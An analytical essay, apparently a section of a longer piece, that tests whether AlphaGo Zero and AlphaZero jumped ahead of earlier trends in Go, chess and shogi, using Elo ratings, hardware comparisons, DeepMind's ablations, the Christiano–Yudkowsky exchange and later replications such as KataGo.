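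A program that beats earlier versions of itself may still play imperfectly. Less than two weeks after *Mastering Chess and Shogi* came out, the commentary *Truth From Zero?* proposed a direct way to check AlphaZero's play. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess ending with seven or fewer pieces, so researchers could measure how often AlphaZero finds the right answer in those positions.

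### What DeepMind built in

AlphaZero started without human games, but it had a good deal of information about each game:

- AlphaZero receives the complete rules. In every position, it has a list of the legal moves and can calculate exactly where each one leads, so it can look ahead in a perfect simulator.
- The rules also determine exactly when a game has ended and who has won. DeepMind set a maximum length, after which a chess or shogi game counts as a draw. For Go it used Tromp–Taylor scoring, which gives a definite score even if the players stop before settling all the boundaries.
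- The network receives the position as a stack of grids that match the board, 17 for Go, 119 for chess and 362 for shogi. Most show where each kind of piece stood in one of the last eight positions. Others cover facts such as whether a chess player may still castle.
- The network's design comes from image recognition and works by combining information from neighbouring points. This suits Go better than chess, where a queen can cross the board in one move.
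- DeepMind adjusts the exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

AlphaZero had no opening book, no table of perfect endings and no values for the pieces. AlphaGo Zero could even fill in its own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. Earlier Go programs all had a rule against this.

The exact format of the moves seems to matter little. For chess and shogi, Silver and colleagues tried a plain list of moves instead of grids, and training was slightly slower but ended with almost the same result. The simulator and the exact result of each game are much more important, because they let DeepMind produce as many correctly labelled games as its computers could play. What the network learns from one game also doesn't carry over to others. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, notes that a network trained on chess cannot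 play Go well.

### MuZero

DeepMind's next program, MuZero, worked without most of the built-in rules. It learns its own model of a game and searches inside that model, as Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019; published in *Nature* in 2020).

MuZero converts the recent positions into a set of numbers called a hidden state. Given a hidden state and a possible move, its model predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. It also predicts p and v from each hidden state, as AlphaZero does from a position. MuZero can therefore look many moves ahead without calculating the resulting board positions. The hidden state does not have to resemble the board, so it can leave out anything that does not affect the choice of move. Training compares MuZero's predictions for up to five moves ahead with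 the rewards, search probabilities and results from the actual game.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a record for average performance on 57 Atari video games, where programs that plan ahead had previously done badly. But the learned model replaces the rules only within the search. MuZero still needs a real game to play, which supplies each new position or screen image, the rewards and the final result. In board games it also receives the list of legal moves in the current position. The record Atari results took 20 billion frames of play for each game, more than ten years at normal speed. Another version, which reused old games more thoroughly, used only 200 million frames, or about 39 days.

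### The scale of training

The AlphaZero figures below come from the 2017 preprint. AlphaGo Lee is the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and Elmo was a leading shogi program.

| | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero, chess | AlphaZero, shogi | AlphaZero, Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | 4.9 million | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Simulations per move | 1,600 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
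| Training steps | 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Positions per step | 2,048 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Training time | 3 days | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Earlier program and time to pass it | AlphaGo Lee, 36 hours | Stockfish, 4 hours | Elmo, under 2 hours | AlphaGo Lee, 8 hours |

AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run used 29 million games, 3.1 million training steps and a network about twice as deep.

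The journal paper gives the same training times as the preprint for chess and shogi, but reports 13 days for Go instead of 34 hours. In the journal's Go run, AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee after 30 hours instead of eight, but needed only 74,000 training steps instead of 165,000. That run also started with one tenth of the preprint's learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters. For training the networks, the preprint lists 64 second-generation tensor processing units (TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks), and the journal paper lists 16.

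According to both papers, AlphaZero played its training games on another 5,000 first-generation TPUs. It passed Stockfish after four hours, which amounts to 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. The 13-day Go run comes to about 178 chip-years. Over the nine hours of chess training, AlphaZero finished about 1,360 games a second.

The four TPUs mentioned at the start of Yudkowsky's essay are the hardware AlphaGo Zero needed to play a match, not to train. At 0.4 seconds a move and roughly 200 moves a game, its 4.9 million training games would take about 12 years to play one after another. To fit them into three days, DeepMind must have run about 1,500 games at once. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000, less than 4 per cent of the games AlphaGo Zero played in training.

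## How far AlphaZero departed from earlier trends

People who call AlphaZero a jump may be referring to the large improvement in Go programs, to the improvement in chess and shogi programs, or to the fact that one method worked for all three games. Each claim has to be compared with a different trend. Go programs were roughly ten years ahead of trend, and chess programs were one or two years ahead. AlphaZero also went from random moves to superhuman play within hours, but that describes a single training run, not the progress of the field.

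### Reconstructing the estimate for Go

Christiano made an estimate for Go during his 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky. He calls the program AlphaZero, but the paper he cites and the rating he uses are for AlphaGo Zero. That paper, by Silver and colleagues, rates AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 after its 40-day run. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) had rated Crazy Stone, the strongest of the older programs it tested, at 1,929. The gap is 3,256 points, which Christiano rounded to 3,200.

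He put earlier progress at about 200 Elo points a year. That is slightly less than one dan (an amateur rank), which the first AlphaGo paper equates with about 230 points. His estimate fits what people knew before AlphaGo. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Grace found that the program Zen had gained close to one dan a year on an online server. She also found that, in an annual challenge against strong teenagers, the head start the best program needed to win shrank by a bit under one stone a year.

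Christiano dated the older program to 2012, five years before AlphaGo Zero:

progress made = 3,200 / 200 = 16 years

years ahead = 16 − 5 = 11

He then subtracted at least two years because AlphaGo Zero played on more powerful hardware, and some more because ratings from self-play tend to exaggerate differences near the top of the scale. That left seven to nine years. In a later edit he gave ten years as his best guess, all things considered, up from the five or six he had given at the start of the conversation.

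### Checking the inputs

The deduction for hardware looks reasonable. In Grace's data, doubling a Go program's computing power seems to add about 100 points, and less as the program gets stronger. Gaining 400 points, or two years of progress, would then take at least 16 times the computing power. The benefit shrinks quickly. In DeepMind's tests, running the first AlphaGo on 176 graphics processors instead of eight, with a similar increase in ordinary processors, raised its rating by only 250 points.

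Some direct evidence also suggests that the ratings exaggerate the gaps between programs. DeepMind had the single-machine version of AlphaGo play older programs that started with four handicap stones. The published ratings imply that AlphaGo should have scored 89 per cent against Crazy Stone and 94 per cent against Zen in these games. It won 77 and 86 per cent. Both results correspond to gaps about 150 to 160 points smaller than the ratings indicate, a difference equal to a little under a year of progress. Ratings for the later programs are harder to check, since older programs were too weak to win games against them. The last 1,446 points, from the version that beat Lee Sedol to AlphaGo Zero, therefore depend almost entirely on games among DeepMind's own programs.

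Another correction makes the jump larger. The first AlphaGo paper lists the version of Crazy Stone it tested as being from 2015, not 2012. That leaves only two years between the programs, so AlphaGo Zero would be 14 years ahead before any deductions. Alternatively, one can keep 2012 as the start and assume a weaker program. Zen was at 5 dan around then, and the 2015 Crazy Stone was listed at 6 dan. If the best program of 2012 was one dan weaker than the 2015 Crazy Stone, AlphaGo Zero gained about 3,490 points in five years and was 12 years ahead.

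The table changes one of Christiano's inputs at a time. All the results are before deductions for hardware and self-play.

| Assumption | Years of progress made | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's figures | 16 | 11 |
| Earlier trend of 230 points a year | 14 | 9 |
| Earlier trend of 165 points a year | 19 | 14 |
| Older program dates from 2015 | 16 | 14 |
| Best program of 2012 was one dan weaker | 17 | 12 |
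| True gain a quarter smaller | 12 | 7 |

The slower trend of 165 points a year comes from DeepMind's ratings. GnuGo, which used methods older than Monte Carlo tree search, scored 431, about 1,500 points below Crazy Stone. If GnuGo represents the best play of 2006, programs gained about 165 points a year over the next nine years.

With the corrected date, the starting figure is 12 to 14 years. Subtracting two to four years, as Christiano did, leaves 8 to 12. His final guess of 10 is in the middle of that range, though he reached it from a different starting point.

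### How early the win over Lee Sedol came

The size of the jump is separate from when programs beat the best humans. Yudkowsky wrote in January 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten the trend in Go by at least a decade. The AlphaGo paper, however, says only that people had expected a win over a professional to be at least a decade away, which is a statement about forecasts rather than the trend.

Christiano thought that AlphaGo had arrived only slightly ahead of schedule. He estimated that the programs of 2012 were four or five stones weaker than the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, and that this AlphaGo was within one or two stones of the best humans. If programs had improved by one stone a year, they would have caught up with the best humans between 2017 and 2019, one to three years after Lee Sedol lost. He also thought that one expert's bad forecast should have little influence on how surprising the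 result seems.

The 2015 date also weakens this argument. AlphaGo's 4–1 win suggests that it was about 240 points stronger than Lee Sedol, which would put Lee near 3,500 on DeepMind's scale, though five games give only a rough figure. If that figure is about right, the earlier trend would have reached his level between about 2020 and 2023, depending on the starting program and the rate of progress. AlphaGo would have been about four to seven years early. The experts were too pessimistic, but someone extrapolating the ratings in 2015 would also have been badly wrong.

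### Stones against Elo

Christiano first made his estimate in stones, and Yudkowsky distrusted the unit. He asked what the history of chess would look like if it were measured in pawn handicaps. Going from amateur 5 dan to the top professional level in four years seemed to him an enormous leap, however few stones it came to. He also doubted whether Zen's 5 dan rank, earned in games with 15 seconds a move, would have held up outside narrow conditions. His main worry was that someone might have searched in hindsight for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable.

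Christiano replied that by "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, the difference that one stone makes between strong amateurs, so the two units differ only by a constant factor. AlphaGo Zero's lead of 3,256 points over Crazy Stone is about 14 stones at 230 points each. At a stone a year, that is 14 years of progress, and subtracting Christiano's five years puts AlphaGo Zero nine years ahead instead of 11.

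The Elo value of a real handicap stone varies. Under the rules DeepMind used, a four-stone handicap gave the weaker side three free moves. This raised the rating of the program Pachi by 458 points, Zen's by 525 and Crazy Stone's by 597, or about 153, 175 and 199 points for each free move. The stronger the program, the more a free move was worth. If this continues at higher levels, AlphaGo Zero's advantage in actual handicap stones was smaller than 14, and its progress would look more ordinary on a graph in those units than on one in Elo. Yudkowsky was right that the choice of units could matter, but it makes little difference to Christiano's estimate, because he didn't use "handicap" to mean actual stones.

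Christiano also had an answer to the charge of hindsight, since his graph of Go progress predated AlphaGo. Yudkowsky himself called Elo the obvious measure, and the departure from earlier trends is clear in Elo.

The broader objection is still a good one, because someone free to choose the measure, the period and the group of people can usually find a smooth curve afterwards. Ratings for every version DeepMind trained between 2014 and 2017 might well rise in small steps, but outsiders didn't have those ratings and so could not have used them to predict the result of the match in Seoul. The same freedom can also make steady progress look like a jump. The question "Has a program beaten a professional on even terms?" has only two possible answers, so the answer must change suddenly even if programs improve by the same amount every year.

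### Human games and pure self-play

AlphaGo Zero's lead over the older programs built up in four steps, and only the last came from a program that learned without human games. The ratings below come from the two AlphaGo papers. "AlphaGo Fan" is the version that beat Fan Hui.

| Program | Rating | Gain over the program above | Gain in years at 200 points a year | Learned from human games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
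| Crazy Stone, 2015 | 1,929 | – | – | Yes |
| AlphaGo Fan, October 2015 | 3,144 | 1,215 | 6.1 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 | 3.0 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 5.6 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 1.6 | No |

About 90 per cent of the gain came from programs first trained on human games. The step to pure self-play added 327 points, or 1.6 years of progress at the old rate. It came about nine months after Master, so it was less than a year ahead of the old trend. According to DeepMind (2018), AlphaZero won 61 per cent of its games against AlphaGo Zero, a lead of about 78 points, or less than five months of progress at that rate.

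Self-play still mattered. Master already used the learning method and network design that DeepMind later published for AlphaGo Zero, along with human games and some hand-engineered features. Part of Master's gain can therefore be credited to the method, but none of it to learning without human games. The claim that AlphaZero jumped ten years ahead by discarding human knowledge wrongly credits AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero with progress made by the three programs before them.

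AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as coming from one advance, so the size of each step also matters. No step in the table is worth ten years, the threshold in its study of historical trends. The largest, from Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Fan, is worth about six, or between five and six after subtracting the months between the two programs. By AI Impacts' rule that two unusually fast steps in a row begin a new trend, Go had a jump of five or six years in 2015, another fast step in early 2016, and then a much steeper trend. The same ratings show a jump of about ten years if the whole AlphaGo project counts as one advance.

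Go programs had also made jumps of a few years before 2015. In Grace's data on the annual challenge, the head start that programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, a gain about three years ahead of a trend of one stone a year. In another period, it did not change for three years. The period from 2015 to 2017 was different because several such gains came one after another.

### Chess

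AlphaZero's chess results were much closer to trend. In the 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues report that it won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. That is a score of 64 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. Grace found that the best chess programs gained about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007, so the lead equalled two years of progress at that rate. But DeepMind used the version of Stockfish that had won the 2016 computer championship a year earlier, so AlphaZero was only about one year ahead of trend. The 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018 gives a smaller lead of about 50 points.

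Critics thought even this was too generous. In the 2017 match each program had one minute for each move, so Stockfish could not save time on easy moves and spend it on difficult ones. DeepMind gave Stockfish 64 processor threads but only one gigabyte of memory for positions it had already analysed. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second, or 4.2 billion a minute, and could store only a small fraction of them. It also had no opening book. One commenter on Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a January 2018 post by the computer scientist Ed Felten, accused DeepMind of cheating and guessed that AlphaZero's real rating was about 2,780, several hundred points below Stockfish's. Felten agreed that more tests were needed to judge AlphaZero, but doubted that its rating could be nearly that low.

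DeepMind later answered much of this criticism. It reported that AlphaZero had also won matches against the latest development version of Stockfish, against a variant with a strong opening book, and from the openings used in the 2016 championship. The hardware remained hard to compare, because AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips and Stockfish on ordinary processors. AlphaZero examined only about 80,000 positions a second, but it used far more computation than Stockfish to evaluate each one.

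A large jump in chess ratings may not have been possible. Felten put Stockfish at about 3,400 and AlphaZero at about 3,500. Drawing on research by Ken Regan, he estimated that perfect play would rate only about 3,600. He reasoned that a player who makes a mistake on one move in 100, in games that last 50 moves, plays about half its games perfectly and at least draws those against a perfect opponent. It therefore scores at least 25 per cent, which puts it less than 200 points below perfect play. If Felten's ceiling was right, no program could have beaten Stockfish's rating by more than 200 points, the equivalent of four years of progress, however revolutionary its design. Stockfish's later gains suggest that the ceiling was higher than he thought, but frequent draws would still have made a big improvement look small.

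The longer record of chess programs is also fairly smooth. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which tests programs against one another on standard hardware. The ratings from 1984 to 2018 show no ten-year jump, but they do show a smaller one. AI Impacts' page on chess gives it as four years in 2008, while its page on AGI gives it as a bit over five years in 2007.

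Part of that jump came from new test computers. In 2008 the association moved to machines with faster processors, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. This raised the average program's rating by about 120 points, or 2.4 years of progress. At about the same time, a new version of the program Rybka took the lead. Two other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also jumped when that version appeared, so better software accounted for the rest, perhaps two or three years of progress.

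DeepMind never released AlphaZero for others to test, so it is not in the Swedish series. The series can therefore show only whether the rest of the field jumped. Grace, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, reads AlphaZero's 2017 rating as just below 3,500 from a small and poorly labelled graph. The top rating on the Swedish list was 3,529 in 2019 and 3,558 in July 2020. The two scales may not match exactly, but programs that anyone could run on an ordinary computer seem to have reached AlphaZero's level within two or three years.

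### What neural networks did for Stockfish

In 2020 Stockfish's developers also gave their program a neural network, which replaced the handwritten expert rules it had used to judge positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes a small network that runs efficiently on ordinary processors, an idea that came from shogi programs. The developers trained it on Stockfish's evaluations of millions of positions. Unlike AlphaZero, the new Stockfish still used conventional alpha-beta search.

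The network roughly halved the speed of the search but still made the program stronger. Early tests found a gain of at least 80 points, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Results posted in *SPCC*, a thread on a computer chess forum, showed a gain of 112 points, and one user guessed that ordinary development would have needed about three years to catch up. Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that the official release was about 130 points stronger than the previous version. At the historical rate of 50 points a year, that is 2.6 years of progress.

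Stockfish's developers estimated that version 14 was at least 400 Elo points stronger than version 7, a leading program of 2016. The old trend would have produced about 250 points in the five years between them. The extra 150 points equal about three years of progress at the old rate, spread over several releases. Matches between versions of one program may exaggerate the difference, as they may have done in Go. Even if the estimate is accurate, neural networks seem to have brought chess a modest jump and a somewhat steeper trend.

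In 2021 Yudkowsky said he would expect the chess trend to jump for DeepMind's programs, but he had no strong opinion about it and did not remember anyone being surprised. He pointed out that DeepMind had been aiming for generality. Chess programs were already so good that there was little interest in making them better, so DeepMind tried to match them with simpler code that could do more. The chess results therefore count against the claim that AlphaZero raised playing strength far above trend in every game, but they are weak evidence about the value of a general method.

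### Shogi

AlphaZero's lead was much larger in shogi. In the preprint it won 90 games against Elmo, drew two and lost eight, a lead of about 400 Elo points. The result was similar in DeepMind's later match, where AlphaZero won 91.2 per cent of the games.

AI Impacts' historical study did not include a trend for shogi, which is needed to convert this lead into years. The lead would equal eight years of progress if shogi programs had been improving at 50 points a year, as chess programs had, or two years at the Go programs' rate of 200 points a year. Shogi programs were probably improving faster than the chess rate, because draws are rare in shogi and do not compress the ratings as they do in chess. Computer shogi was also less mature, and its best programs had only recently begun to defeat human champions. Captured pieces can return to the board on the other side, and *Learning to Play* estimates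 that shogi has about 10^71 possible positions, against 10^47 for chess. A jump of several years is plausible, but a reliable estimate would require a series of ratings for earlier shogi programs.

### Several games with one method

Generality may be the better reason to call AlphaZero a jump. In *Learning to Play*, Aske Plaat finds it surprising that one design could play three such different games, and calls AlphaZero the first system to show that a program can be both general and strong. AI Impacts considered the same argument and asked whether anyone had cared enough about playing several games with one system to work on it, but did not investigate.

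Before AlphaZero, there was already an established measure of generality in game playing, with a history of competing programs. Since 2005, researchers have held General Game Playing competitions, in which programs receive the rules of unfamiliar games and have only minutes to prepare. The first AlphaGo paper mentions general game playing among the fields that had already benefited from Monte Carlo tree search.

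A contestant in General Game Playing has to read the rules and start playing almost at once, usually on an ordinary computer. DeepMind instead trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, for hours or days, on thousands of specialised chips, and its engineers wrote the code that represented each game's board and moves. AlphaZero never competed in General Game Playing, and its results against Stockfish and Elmo cannot show how it would have done, so its departure from the trend on that measure cannot be given in years.

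Counting games does not help much either. By 2015 DeepMind had already trained one kind of neural network to play dozens of Atari video games, using a separate copy for each game, as AlphaZero later did. AlphaZero's three games were a step backwards in the number of games one method could learn. AlphaZero did raise the number of classic board games in which one learning method beat the best specialised programs, from one, after AlphaGo Zero, to three. But that measure has too short a history to show a trend, and choosing it after seeing AlphaZero's results favours AlphaZero.

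A fairer test would track the strength of programs that teach themselves a particular game. Researchers had been building such programs for chess for decades. The preprint's references include Sebastian Thrun's *Learning to Play the Game of Chess* (1995) and *Giraffe* (2015), a chess program trained by reinforcement learning whose creator, Matthew Lai, later worked on AlphaZero. None of these programs could compete with the best hand-built ones. AlphaZero surpassed the hand-built programs in a single step, so it would very probably count as a large jump in self-taught chess. The size of the jump is hard to measure because nobody rated the older programs on a common scale.

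In chess, AlphaZero therefore departed sharply from earlier trends in generality but not in playing strength. The improvement over the strongest existing program was equal to a year or two of progress, while the best program that needed no chess expertise went from weak to world-leading.

### Training speed and progress between systems

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Grace estimates that the field of computer Go took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman play. Side by side, these figures make it look as if DeepMind compressed decades of progress into a day and a half.

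The comparison confuses a program's improvement during training with improvement in the best Go program. A pupil who learns in one year some mathematics that took centuries to work out hasn't advanced mathematics by centuries. AlphaGo Zero started well below GnuGo's rating of 431 and passed 3,739 in 36 hours, a gain of more than 3,300 points, or over 16 years of progress at 200 points a year. But DeepMind could have repeated the run every week and got the same gain each time without the best Go program getting any stronger.

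Progress in the field is the improvement in the best available system. Master had already beaten the world's best Go players when AlphaGo Zero was still playing random moves. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero was 327 Elo points stronger than Master. In chess, AlphaZero took four hours of training to catch up with Stockfish, a program anyone could already download, and moved somewhat further ahead in the remaining five.

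In 2018, Christiano argued that the shape of the training curve was almost irrelevant to the speed of AI takeoff, because machine-learning systems usually go from very bad to very good within days of training. He proposed comparing a new system with the best one its developers could have trained six months earlier. The table of successive Go programs comes close to that comparison. It shows gains of 327 to 1,215 points over intervals of five to ten months, when the old trend would have produced gains of 80 to 170.

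Training time can still affect the pace of progress indirectly. DeepMind needed several months to train AlphaGo Lee. Developers who can finish a run in days can try many more ideas in a year, so the best systems may improve faster. Any such effect would already be included in the ratings of the resulting programs, so adding training speed to the ten-year estimate for Go would count it twice.

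## What caused the jump in Go

AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend in Go. That lead could have come from new ideas or a bigger budget, and only a new idea would support the argument from a single discovery. If DeepMind bought the jump with computers and staff, it mainly shows what can happen when a rich company enters a neglected field. DeepMind's own experiments, and later attempts to copy its programs, suggest that most of the gain came from ideas. But there were several ideas, and DeepMind's money helped bring them together within two years.

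### A neglected field

In March 2016, just before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage asked in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* how sudden AlphaGo's progress was. He estimated that DeepMind's team had 15 to 20 people, while Facebook had one or two working on its Go program. He could find no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, whereas the largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920, plus 280 graphics chips. He argued that comparing that version with Crazy Stone confuses the best play a small team can achieve on little hardware with the best play a large team can achieve on much more.

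DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on many hardware set-ups. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo two seconds a move in these tests, and Crazy Stone five.

| Program | Ordinary processors | Graphics chips | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, 2015 | 32 | 0 | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| AlphaGo | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
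| AlphaGo | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

Brundage pointed out that additional hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength, and that with one graphics chip it was only slightly better than Crazy Stone, an earlier program. He concluded that AlphaGo was probably better than earlier programs on equal hardware, but by much less than the headline comparison suggested.

The result with one chip is a weak basis for that conclusion. A single chip had to run both of AlphaGo's neural networks, and adding a second raised the rating by 557 points. The next six chips together added only 152. With two chips, AlphaGo was already 809 points ahead of Crazy Stone, equal to about four years of progress at the old rate.

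If each doubling of computing power added 100 points, as in Grace's data, Crazy Stone would have needed nearly 800 times as much to match AlphaGo on eight graphics chips. Crazy Stone could not use graphics chips. Neural networks let Go programs use this hardware, which was already on sale, so the jump is a small example of a compute overhang.

Training the networks took a fair but not extraordinary amount of hardware. DeepMind used 50 graphics chips for about three weeks of training on human games, one day of self-play training, and one week of training the network that estimates the winner. That comes to about four chip-years, not counting failed experiments or the computation used to generate self-play games.

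### What other teams were doing

Other teams were already using deep learning in Go. Facebook's program darkfmcts3 had risen two or three dan in a few months to reach 5 dan, though Crazy Stone was still ahead at 6 dan. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan, reportedly because its developers had added neural networks. If that rank was accurate, the best rival program was about 230 points stronger than those DeepMind had tested, which would reduce AlphaGo's lead by about a year.

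Forecasts had also varied more than DeepMind's announcement implied. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had expected a win over a top professional to take another decade. But in 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, an expert on game-playing AI, told Brundage that it would take five years at most. According to Alex Champandard, game AI specialists at a meeting about a year before AlphaGo's win generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

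Yamashita's forecast was nearly right, but progress slowed after he made it, so the same method used in 2015 would probably have given a later date. The view Champandard reported is more relevant, because it was a prediction of what a large investment would do. Brundage reasoned similarly about the coming match. He extended the relationship between graphics chips and ratings to about five minutes of thinking per move, and got a rating roughly equal to Lee Sedol's.

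Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from the speed of the gains. In his 2017 essay for MIRI, he wrote that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. In his view, important ideas often start out with little funding, so low spending on Go does not explain away the jump. Both explanations could be true, and separating them requires knowing how much each idea added when the hardware stayed about the same.

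### What each part added

DeepMind also tested the first AlphaGo with different combinations of its move network, value network (which estimates the winner) and quick games removed. The tests ran on one machine with 48 processors and up to eight graphics chips.

| Parts in use | Rating |
|---|---|
| Both networks and quick games | 2,890 |
| Move network and quick games | 2,416 |
| Both networks, no quick games | 2,177 |
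| Value network and quick games | 2,077 |
| Value network only | 1,655 |
| Move network only, with no search | 1,517 |
| Quick games only | 1,457 |

Without its networks, AlphaGo lost 1,433 points and fell well below Crazy Stone, so DeepMind did not win by running an old type of program on a bigger computer. But how much each part added depends on the other parts present. The value network added 474 points to a program that already had the move network, and 620 to one that did not.

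For AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues tested two changes in network design. AlphaGo Lee had used plain convolutional networks, in which each layer works only on the output of the layer before. AlphaGo Zero used a residual network, in which the input to each block of layers is added to the block's output, making very deep networks easier to train. It also combined the move and value networks into one. The researchers trained all four combinations of these designs on the same two million self-play games and gave each the same search.

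| Comparison | Difference in Elo |
|---|---|
| Residual network against plain convolutional network | Over 600 |
| One joint network against two separate ones | About 600 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search against its network alone | 2,130 |

The two design changes together added about 1,200 points, while the whole gap between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero was 1,446. Neither change has much to do with learning without human games. Kaiming He and colleagues had introduced residual networks for image recognition. The joint network helped partly because it needed less computation, but Silver and colleagues thought it helped more by making both tasks share one representation of the position.

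The experiment may understate the value of a good network, because all four networks learned from games that the best design had already produced. In a full training run, a weaker network would also have produced weaker games to learn from.

Search made the largest difference in the table, but tree search was not new in 2017. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network still had an Elo rating of 3,055, more than 1,100 points above Crazy Stone.

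DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human moves, and compared it with one that had learned from self-play. The human-trained network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, getting 54 per cent right against 49 per cent. But the self-play version was beating it within 24 hours of training and became much stronger, though the paper plots the gap without giving a figure. Self-play was therefore better than imitation alone, but the comparison does not show that human games were harmful as a starting point, since Master began with them and came within 327 points of AlphaGo Zero.

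Hardware used during matches cannot explain these later gains. AlphaGo Lee ran on 48 TPUs, while Master and AlphaGo Zero each ran on four.

### Copying AlphaGo Zero with more and less money

DeepMind published its method but not its code, so other teams had to rebuild the program. Facebook did so with a large budget and called its version ELF OpenGo. By April 2018, six months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, Facebook had a prototype that later won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals while running on a single graphics chip. The main training run described in *ELF OpenGo* used 2,000 graphics chips and reached superhuman strength in nine days.

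Leela Zero had no such budget and relied on volunteers who donated time on their own graphics chips, as *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes. In early matches, a prototype of Facebook's ELF OpenGo beat it by 980 games to 18. Leela Zero kept training for well over a year and eventually became stronger than ELF OpenGo, helped partly by games that Facebook's networks had generated. A published idea was therefore enough to reach superhuman play without a rich company's computers, but it took much longer.

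Much of the computation used to train earlier Go programs turned out to be avoidable. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program trained from random play on about 27 graphics chips for 19 days, or 1.4 chip-years. KataGo was slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo, which had needed about 74 chip-years on the same type of chip. Wu estimated that KataGo was also at least ten times as efficient as Leela Zero.

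No single change produced this fiftyfold saving. Wu removed six improvements one at a time in shorter runs and measured how much longer KataGo needed to reach the same strength. Four of the improvements could apply to other games. For example, KataGo searches most moves quickly and only some thoroughly, so it finishes more games and has more results to learn from. Each of these four reduced the training needed by a factor of between 1.25 and 1.6, and together they reduced it by a factor of about 3.6. The other two relied on knowledge of Go, such as training the network to predict which player will own each point on the board, and together reduced the training needed by a factor of about 2.6.

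Multiplying all six gives a factor of about nine. Wu suspected the true figure was higher, because several improvements were still becoming more valuable when the short runs ended. Differences in software probably explain some of the rest. The efficiency gains may not carry over fully to other games, as *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) cautions about chess.

KataGo suggests that DeepMind needed so much computing power partly because nobody had yet worked out more efficient methods. If the graphics chips of 2015 were ten times slower than Wu's, his method would have taken about 14 chip-years on them, or 100 days on the 50 chips that DeepMind used to train the first AlphaGo. But Wu had the advantage of knowing that self-play would work. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), later KataGo networks still used over 15,000 chip-days of training, about 30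 times as much as the original needed to overtake ELF OpenGo.

### How strength rises with computing power

The replications changed the method and the budget together. Andy Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, kept the method fixed and varied only the computing power, which is a cleaner way to study the budget. He used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. The boards ranged from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and the networks from a single artificial neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He then played saved versions of the models against one another and compared the best with a program that plays perfectly.

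At each level of computing power, Jones took the strongest model. Very small budgets produced only random play. Above a threshold, strength rose steadily until it approached perfect play:

rating gain = 500 × log₁₀(new computing power / old computing power)

Ten times the training therefore added 500 Elo points. Doubling the training added about 150, enough to win roughly two games in three. Jones noticed the same odds in a simple contest where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two times out of three. He suggested that training might work similarly, by giving each player a larger pool of strategies in which to find a good one.

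Computing power spent on training could also replace search during play. With ten times as much training, a model could play equally well with about one fifteenth as much search. This surprised Jones, who had expected improving play through search to take much less computing power than improving it through training. His explanation was that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

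Jones had wondered whether strength would spike at some level of computing power, which might mean that a model had discovered a key insight about the game. He found no spikes, though he warned that this could be because Hex has simple rules. Every model used AlphaZero's method, so the smooth curve is not evidence about the effect of insights by researchers. A better method would move the whole curve. If Hex's rate applied to Go, KataGo's fiftyfold saving would add about 850 points at a fixed level of computing power.

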